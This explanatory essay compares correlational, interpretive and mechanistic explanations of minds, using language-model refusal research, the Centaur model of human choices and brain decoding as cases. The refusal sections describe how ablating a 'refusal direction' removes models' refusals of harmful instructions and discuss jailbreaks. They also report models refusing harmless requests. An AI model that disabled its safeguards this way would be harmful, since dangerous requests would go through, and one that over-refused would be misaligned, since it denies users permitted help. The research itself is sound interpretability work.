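# Mechanistic, interpretive and correlational explanations of cognition in AI systems and brains

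## What are the three ways of explaining a mind?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have three main ways of explaining behaviour. A correlational method finds what varies together with a behaviour or a mental state, without changing anything in the system. For example, a neuroscientist might record brain activity while people look at pictures, then predict from the recording whether a person saw a face or a house. An interpretive method gives behaviour a meaning, usually by attributing beliefs, desires or reasons. For instance, we might say that a man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, operations and organisation that produce a behaviour, as when a physiologist explains how muscle and valves make the heart pump blood. Philosophers disagree about how much more a mechanism requires.

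A correlational explanation identifies what an observer can look at to predict a behaviour. An interpretive explanation gives the reason for the behaviour, or at least a reason under which it makes sense. A mechanistic explanation shows how the system produces it. All three can be true of the same event, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing, so it helps to explain a single behaviour in each way.

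A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests. Someone asks such a model how to build a bomb, and it replies that it can't help with that. Why does it refuse?

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed below. Each layer $l$ computes a function of what the layer before it produced:

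$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

Each $a$ is an activation, the number or list of numbers that part of a network produces while processing an input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, but the weights, which are the numbers set during training that define each function $f$, stay the same.

A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies some information across accordingly. The MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to give a single number.

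Each attention head and MLP reads a running list of numbers for the token and adds its output to those numbers rather than overwriting them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) defines it as the sum of the outputs of every layer's attention heads and MLP. An experimenter can also add something to the sum.

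At each token, the residual stream is a list of a few thousand numbers, so it marks a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually record activations on many prompts that a model refuses and many that it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

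### One refusal, explained three times

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a correlational result in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains an unsafe prompt (such as a request for a real person's phone number), an unanswerable one (such as a request for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist), and a near-copy of each without the trigger for refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes on them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Across six models, probes at a single layer separated the unsafe prompts from their matched controls with 82 to 86 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Because the prompts in a set share topic and wording,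 the probes can't have succeeded merely by detecting a suspicious topic.

The probes could still have been detecting either that a request was unsafe or that the model was about to refuse it. Son and colleagues kept only those sets in which every model refused the prompts it should refuse and answered the controls. Both descriptions are therefore true of exactly the same safety prompts in their data, and no probe trained on that contrast can distinguish them.

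The interpretive explanation is that the model refuses because it judges the request harmful. This implies that the model should also say the request is harmful when someone asks. The explanation depends on distinguishing the judgement from the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for cases where the two diverge, using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, clustered by whether the model refused.

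The team extracted a direction from each position and ran what they call a reply inversion task. To a harmless request they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations turned "No" into "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though on ordinary requests the same direction makes a model decline. In their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* they conclude that a model sometimes refuses a request even though it judges that request harmless. For refusals of that kind the interpretive explanation is wrong, and a reader of the transcript would have no way to know. (The word "judge" carries some weight here. The team measures a model's "belief" by which cluster its activations fall into, and whether that deserves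 the name is a separate matter.)

A mechanistic explanation has to identify which parts of a system compute what. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. A follow-up note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research reports, describes another refusal, in which the model had to piece the word "bomb" together from its letters. The note explains the refusal in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Once the model has assembled the word, features for bombs and weapons become active. These activate features for harmful requests and for refusals, which make "I" the likely next word, as in "I can't help". The researchers found no feature specific to *making* a bomb. The refusal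 seems to have depended mostly on the word itself, rather than on the model weighing up what the user was asking for. Neither a probe's accuracy nor the refusal itself would have revealed this.

Mechanistic evidence so far suggests that refusal involves a minority of the network's parts and that no single part controls it. Cheng and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the connections between components carry 85 per cent of the effect when an experimenter adds a refusal direction. Natural refusals may depend on different connections from these artificially induced ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a test on refusals that a model produced by itself, using activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run to measure the effect on the output. Patching in the output of a single attention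 head from a prompt that the model answered reversed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones.

### Pearl's three rungs

The evidence so far varies in strength, and researchers usually grade it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through the ladder using refusal as their example. Let $y = 1$ if the model refuses and $y = 0$ if it complies, and let $h$ be the activations at a chosen layer, possibly after a change of coordinates.

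**Association.** Do certain activations go together with refusal? In symbols, does

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

hold, so that knowing $h$ changes the probability of a refusal? The probes of Son and colleagues answer yes. This licenses the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer: an outside observer can read it there, whether or not the network uses it. It doesn't license the claim that the model represents refusal at that layer, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else entirely, which affects both $h$ and the refusal.

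**Intervention.** Does changing the activations change the refusal? An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. The comparison is between

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y)$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter sets $h$ to the value $\tilde{h}$, regardless of what the network would have computed, and lets the remaining layers run as normal. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took a refusal direction $r$, computed by subtracting averages as described above. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions. Then they removed it at every layer and token, by subtracting from each activation whatever part of it lay along $r$, and the models' refusals of 100 harmful instructions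 fell away.

According to Joshi and colleagues, such a result justifies the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

Later work on the same example supports them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal or that models wrongly refuse, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of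 harmful and harmless requests together. Since adding any of these different directions produces refusal, success with one is weak evidence that the network itself relies on it. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still turned down roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the vague or impossible requests.

**Counterfactual.** Here the question concerns a single case. A jailbreak has worked: on prompt $x_0$, with activations $h_0$, the model gave the harmful answer $y_0$. Is there some $\tilde{h}$ for which

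$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$$

would have been a refusal? An intervention that raises the refusal rate over a thousand prompts may still fail on this one, so an average doesn't settle it. A positive answer licenses the claim that, for this run of the network, the change would have caused a refusal. It licenses nothing about other prompts.

Pearl's method for working out counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction uses everything observed about the case to infer its background conditions. Action sets the variable of interest to a new value. Prediction works out the result with those background conditions held fixed. Abduction is the hard part for a patient who died untreated, since nobody can run her illness again. A network seems easier, because an experimenter can feed in the same prompt, switch off any random sampling, change one activation and read the output. Joshi and colleagues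 argue that standard activation patching still performs only the action step, because it lacks a structural model, which specifies the variables, how they affect one another and what stays fixed. They add that a patch may alter how the rest of the network processes its input, and that the outcome can depend on where the replacement activation came from and how strongly the experimenter applied it. They leave open the question of when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

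How much this matters probably depends on the question. A rerun shows whether this exact edit would have changed this exact output. It may not show whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the harm, because someone must first decide which numbers make up "recognising the harm" and which ones an edit should leave alone.

Evidence on one rung doesn't support a claim on the rung above, though published papers often don't follow this rule strictly. Correlational methods, by definition, stay on the association rung. A mechanistic explanation needs interventions and an account of how the parts work together. Adding a refusal direction is an intervention, but by itself it explains very little about how a model normally comes to refuse. Interpretive explanations don't belong to a particular rung. The explanation "It judged the request harmful" might rest on a transcript, a probe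 or the reply inversion task, and it is only as secure as the evidence supporting it.

### A disputed name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that he wanted to distinguish tracing computations inside image classifiers from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. The work then moved to language models, where computational linguists had been studying network internals since about 2016, often with similar techniques. A newer community, drawn largely by worries about AI risk, grew up beside them without much contact. As a result, the term now has four meanings: research that finds causal mechanisms, any research that looks inside a model, whatever the newer community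 produces, and interpretability research in general. One popular guide, for example, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique. Accounts of the field's history also differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents Olah as among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and describe its scope and standards as still evolving. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the term in its causal sense and apply it to anyone who does such work, whatever their community. In that sense, which is the helpful one for comparing kinds of explanation, mechanistic interpretability is research that seeks mechanistic explanations of trained neural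 networks.

### Why networks are a special case

Neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's neurons, have limited choice about which ones, and can show an animal or a person only so many stimuli. Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that none of these limits applies to an artificial network. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, much faster and without laboratory work. Neuroscientists can also stimulate or silence some brain tissue, but they can't set one cell to an exact value, leave everything else alone, and then replay the same moment with a different value. Researchers do this routinely in networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this ability to intervene is what makes rigorous study possible in networks and not in the human brain.

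So missing data is seldom the reason researchers fail to explain a network, which makes networks a good place to learn what each kind of explanation can deliver when measurement is no obstacle. This advantage depends on having the model's weights. Son and colleagues note that their analysis works only on models whose internals are open to inspection. An outsider studying a closed commercial model has only prompts and replies, much as a psychologist has questions and answers.

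## Does predicting behaviour explain it?

Psychologists disagreed about prediction and explanation long before language models existed. Lee Cronbach's *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), a presidential address to the American Psychological Association, describes a field split in two. Experimental psychologists change people's circumstances and observe what happens. Correlational psychologists study existing differences between individuals, groups or species, including many that nobody could produce in a laboratory. Each discipline discards the variation that the other studies. If two groups of children learn to read by different methods, an experimenter compares the group averages and counts the variation within each group as error. A correlational psychologist wants to know which children learn fastest, and would prefer that they had all had the same lessons. The split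 also appeared in a survey of psychologists' heroes, where esteem for famous experimenters correlated at −0.80 with esteem for famous correlational researchers.

Experiments are on the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder and correlational studies are on the rung below, but Cronbach, a correlational psychologist himself, thought the two disciplines needed each other. He wrote that apart they "can give only wrong answers or no answers at all" to some important problems. He also complained that his own side's theories hadn't kept up with its statistics. Success at practical prediction had led researchers to study their tests instead of the mental processes behind them. Sixty years later, in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) still find the same division between research on how cognition works in general and research on how people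 differ in intelligence.

### General intelligence, with and without a common cause

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The pattern holds for very different tests and in many populations, so a vocabulary score is some guide to how a person will do on a puzzle. Psychologists summarise it with factor analysis, which in its simplest form describes a person's standardised score on test $i$ as

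$$z_i = \lambda_i g + u_i$$

Here $g$ is the general factor, one number per person. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how closely test $i$ follows $g$, and $u_i$ is the part specific to that test. If the $u_i$ are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. If the loadings are all about 0.7, every correlation is near 0.5. For sixteen tests, sixteen loadings replace 120 correlations.

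So far $g$ is only a summary, but Charles Spearman, who introduced it in 1904, attributed it to a mental energy that people have in different amounts. Later proposed causes include processing speed, working memory and brain size. The factor analysis doesn't require any such cause, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* by building a model without one.

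They borrowed the idea from ecology. Healthy lakes might be healthy in many respects at once because their plants, animals and water sustain one another, with no single "lake factor" behind it all. Mental abilities may work in a similar way. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. In the model, ability $i$ has level $x_i$ and grows according to

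$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term makes the ability grow at a rate set by $a_i$ and level off at $K_i$, a limit that depends on biological resources such as the size of the relevant neural system. The second term adds the help it gets from other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. People differ in their $a$ and $K$ values, while $M$ is the same for everyone. Growth stops when

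$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

so an ability ends up above its own limit by the amount of help it receives.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew every limit independently, so that a high limit for memory meant nothing for language. With no mutual help the abilities were uncorrelated. With every $M_{ij}$ at 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the equation for these values shows why:

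$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\sum_{j} K_j}{1.05}$$

Each of a person's abilities depends in part on the sum of all sixteen limits, so the abilities rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.51.

Two people can have the same high sum for different reasons, one because of an exceptionally high limit on memory and the other because of an exceptionally high limit on language. There is no single quantity that both have a lot of, so the sum is not just $g$ under another name. van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism (their name for the model) is right, $g$ is an index with no causal role, and searching for it in genes or the brain is useless. A cost-of-living index similarly summarises prices without causing them.

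In another 2006 simulation, the team removed the mutual help and correlated the limits instead, to match the common-cause account. The results looked almost the same. In the simplest cases, the two models imply exactly the same covariances, so researchers could not tell them apart using test scores from a single occasion, however many they collected.

Raising the biological limit on one ability might distinguish mutualism from a common cause. If the limit rose by one unit, then under mutualism, with the values above, that ability would eventually rise by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. If the abilities share a cause but don't help each other, the others wouldn't change. Ordinary training is a less decisive test, because the final levels in the mutualism model depend only on $K$ and $M$. Practice that raises an ability for a while without changing its limit should have no lasting effect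 on any ability, so a training study that finds no lasting transfer doesn't refute mutualism.

Researchers can also follow children over time and check whether a high level of one ability predicts later growth in another. The mutualism model already accounts for one developmental finding, that test scores in the first three years of life predict almost nothing about scores at eighteen, while scores from later childhood predict them fairly well. Common-cause theories have rarely addressed development, so this finding somewhat favours mutualism. Discovering a single biological quantity that accounts for $g$ would instead favour a common cause. In 2006 there were several candidates, but no general agreement on any of them. Both accounts could also be partly right, since the equation allows limits to be correlated while abilities help each other.

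### Centaur

The positive correlations between tests are a coarse pattern, so it's perhaps unsurprising that two mechanisms can produce it. A model that predicted individual choices across most of experimental psychology would have to match far more detail. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a candidate for such a model, called Centaur, by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower set of data).

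The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and Psych-101, a collection of experimental records written out as text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Each transcript gives the instructions and, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what feedback they got. The team kept Llama's weights fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict the key presses.

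Their measure of error is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(c_t)$$

where $p(c_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
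| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Psychologists had written the specialised models for particular kinds of task, and Centaur beat these models on new people in all but one experiment. The other rows show tests of generalisation. In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original task. Psych-101 contains gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and the team deliberately left out logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted brain activity better than Llama did, and the next section discusses this kind of evidence.

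These results are impressive, but the comparison with specialised models is a little unfair. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists normally fit such models to each participant.

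### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that Centaur may be predicting from people's habits and making little use of the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can predict their choices from this pattern without representing anything about how they decide. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt contained no task.

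Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three versions of this test on the four tasks where Centaur does best. One version removed the instructions, one removed everything except the key presses, and one replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

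I think the misleading instruction deserves less weight than they give it. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the transcript still shows that person pressing other keys, so a good predictor should disregard an instruction the person is visibly ignoring. The test with only key presses is harder to dismiss. Even so, Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full transcript, so it must use some of what was missing.

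How much it uses is the subject of a larger test. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and stripped the transcripts in stages across 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{stripped}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

With $k$ options, guessing scores $\ln k$, so $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 at chance. Removing the instructions left $R$ at 0.84. Also replacing the content of stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" lowered $R$ to −0.12, and with choice history alone it was −0.26. On average, then, these models predict worse than chance without what the participants saw and were told. Xie and Zhu's finding held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not across the whole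 set of tasks.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut objection, but Oh and Gobet didn't run the test on Centaur itself. Also, a score below chance means that a model was confidently wrong, perhaps partly because it had never seen a stripped transcript. The experiment shows that the models depend on the content, but not that they use it in anything like the way people do.

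Namazova and colleagues raised a different problem. Imagine a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until, halfway through, they swap. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on nearly every trial, because people mostly stick with one machine and switch only occasionally. If the same model has to play the game itself, it never adapts. So the team let Centaur play, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In some runs it carried on choosing the machine that had stopped paying. Llama, which had predicted choices less accurately, switched more convincingly. (The standard of comparison here was a simulated learner, so this result is less direct than one from human players would be.)

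In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Centaur failed to reproduce that effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task based on total reward, where Centaur averaged 54.12 points against 52.78 for people, and on an overall measure of exploration. So a model can match people on these measures and still miss the pattern the experiment was designed to detect. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and playing.

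Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody had given the model severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it didn't work as people do. When they changed experiments in simple ways or gave absurd instructions, it behaved quite unlike a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from human ones. Bowers and colleagues also argue that even a Centaur that passed every such test might teach psychologists nothing about why people behave as they do.

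The Centaur team has conceded part of this. In *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz told BBC Science Focus that there are "no guarantees" on completely new experiments and that users need to check case by case. Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but got no response before publication. The closest to a general reply is *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Binz and Eric Schulz, another of Centaur's creators. They accept that such models may rely on shortcuts and can produce plausible behaviour for the wrong reasons. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test on people.

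Binz and many of the Centaur team report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that Centaur matched people better than its base model did on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Oh and Gobet's smaller models did less well outside their training data, where only three of fourteen beat the best model without fine-tuning.

### Theory first or prediction first?

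The dispute over Centaur reflects an older one about what psychologists should demand of a theory. Paul Meehl argued in 1967 that they demanded far too little. Physical theories usually predict a number, so better measurements make false ones easier to reject, but psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Meehl noted that among some 55,000 Minnesota high-school students, 91 per cent of the pairings between 45 miscellaneous variables, from birth order to an interest in woodworking, were statistically significant. If nearly all variables are related, a large enough study will nearly always find a difference between groups, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

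Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2021) recommend writing theories as computational models, and illustrate the benefit with pizza. The formula for the area of a circle shows that one 18-inch pizza is more food than two 12-inch pizzas (254 square inches against 226), although the pair sounds like more. Someone relying on intuition could explain either answer afterwards, but someone who has written down the formula has to accept its result. Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio (2021) recommend doing much of this work before collecting any data. They think psychologists accumulate experimental effects and neglect the capacities they want to explain, such as understanding a sentence. They want theorists to start by defining the capacity as a mathematical function, which is the top level of explanation in the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, and to check, for instance, whether a brain could compute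 it in a realistic time.

The growth equation for intelligence shows why this is useful. "Abilities support one another" is compatible with almost any set of test scores. Once someone fixes the equation's parameters, it predicts particular correlations and a particular pattern of development, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. Writing a theory in mathematics isn't sufficient, though. Centaur gives an exact probability for every choice, yet it rules out very little. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from memory. No serious theory of cognition allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes, but Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one if its training data contained it. The paper concludes that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur's success across so many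 experiments is therefore weaker evidence about the mind than the same success would be for a theory that could have failed.

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made the opposing case in 2017. They argued that psychologists had focused so heavily on explanation that they had produced intricate theories with little or no known ability to predict behaviour. A researcher can fit the noise in a small sample by using a flexible theory, or by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Machine learning researchers routinely guard against this by testing models on data that were not used to build them. Yarkoni and Westfall also thought that the model closest to the true causes might not be the best predictor, especially when data are scarce, and that psychologists should often accept the better predictor for now. They thought this would eventually lead to better explanations.

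Centaur provides a small example of how that might happen. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people choose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. Its Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

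Next they picked out the choices that Centaur had predicted but the strategy had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the tie-break rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7, level with Centaur's. The resulting model is a definite claim about how people weigh advice, and it is short enough to read. But the team scored it on the same participants whose choices had suggested the change, so by Yarkoni and Westfall's standard it still has to predict the choices of new participants.

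## What does it show that information can be read out of a brain or a network?

Neuroscientists can look in brain activity for what happens between a stimulus and a key press, which psychologists who record only choices have to guess. The usual method is to train a classifier to predict from the activity what the person saw or is about to do. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and it is called probing when applied to an artificial network.

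### Training a decoder

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain decoding with an imaginary experiment. People look at stripes tilted one of two ways while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels. The experimenters choose a region, such as V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. If the region covers 200 voxels, each trial gives 200 numbers, which mark a point in a 200-dimensional space. The experimenters use a linear classifier to try to separate the points for the two tilts with a flat boundary. They fit the boundary to some of the trials and test it on the rest, then repeat this with different test trials and average the scores. If the average is reliably better than chance, the tilt is decodable from V1.

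A network probe has an activation $h$ in place of the voxels. A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $A$ has one row of weights for each possible label. Multiplying $A$ by $h$ and adding $b$ gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With only two labels, all that matters is a single direction $w$, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone.

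Decoding can find information that doesn't show up in average activity. Neuroscientists had treated one small area as the brain's specialised face module because its average activity rises when people see faces. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which James Haxby's group left that area out and decoded faces from the surrounding cortex.

Researchers can also predict in the other direction, from known properties to activity, which neuroscientists call encoding. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the brain this way, predicting people's fMRI signals from Centaur's activations. Their success means that the activations carry some of the same information as the brain signals, but two systems could share that information and still do the same task in quite different ways.

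### Has the probe just learned the task?

If activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of it. A high score might then reflect what the probe can work out for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that they had made meaningless on purpose. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, in the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Then

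$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also memorised most of the random ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

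*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it unlike a language task. Researchers have since adapted the control to test for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when an experimenter patches them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position,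 and all 50 probes still beat their controls.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. Even then, it may be unclear which property the network encodes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may be reading word identity instead. They fitted an encoding model that reconstructs a network's activations from many properties at once, then removed one property at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. In models of text and speech, removing grammar made the reconstruction worse even when word identity remained, and vice versa. This is better evidence that the networks encode grammar, although it is still correlational.

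### From decodable to used

Ritchie and colleagues define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Decoding can show only that a state meets the first condition. Yet Ritchie and colleagues found that neuroscientists routinely treat decodability as strong evidence of what the brain represents, an inference they call the decoder's dictum.

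One argument holds that if a linear classifier can read information from brain activity, the brain probably can too. If a classifier can distinguish two conditions, the activity must carry information about the difference. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, later areas must have some way to read those patterns, and a neuron that adds up weighted inputs does roughly what a linear classifier does. This is also why neuroscientists distrust nonlinear classifiers, which might extract information that no neuron could.

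Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A linear classifier will use almost any difference between the conditions, including ones the brain doesn't use, and experimenters seldom know which difference it used. Researchers disagree even about why the tilt of stripes can be decoded from V1. Cells there respond to orientation, but they sit in columns too narrow for a typical fMRI voxel to resolve. Decoding may depend on uneven sampling of the columns, on the way V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the image.

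Motion is a clearer counterexample. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. Failures to decode can also mislead. Single-cell recordings show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but researchers who tried to decode it from fMRI signals there failed.

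One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. If people use the same information as the classifier to tell animate from inanimate objects, they should respond faster to objects whose activity lies far from the classifier's boundary. *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* reports this relationship for activity that 92 images evoked in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* uses magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and reports that distances from the boundary began to correlate with reaction times at about the moment when decoding was most accurate.

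Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) then searched the whole visual system in this way. They could decode an object's category throughout the system, but only some areas predicted how people categorised the objects, most strongly the front part of the ventral temporal cortex. A map of where the category is decodable would therefore have greatly overstated how widely the brain uses that information for this task.

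Even when information read out of a brain predicts behaviour, the brain may not use that information, because it may only be correlated with information the brain does use. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether a person is seeing a certain visual illusion. Ritchie and colleagues don't conclude that V1 represents the illusion, since early processing affects later processing, which then determines what the person reports.

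### Removing what a probe found

Network researchers can test more directly whether a network uses information. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense did not help with the answer. Probes could still read the tense. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, so its presence was little evidence that they needed it for the task.

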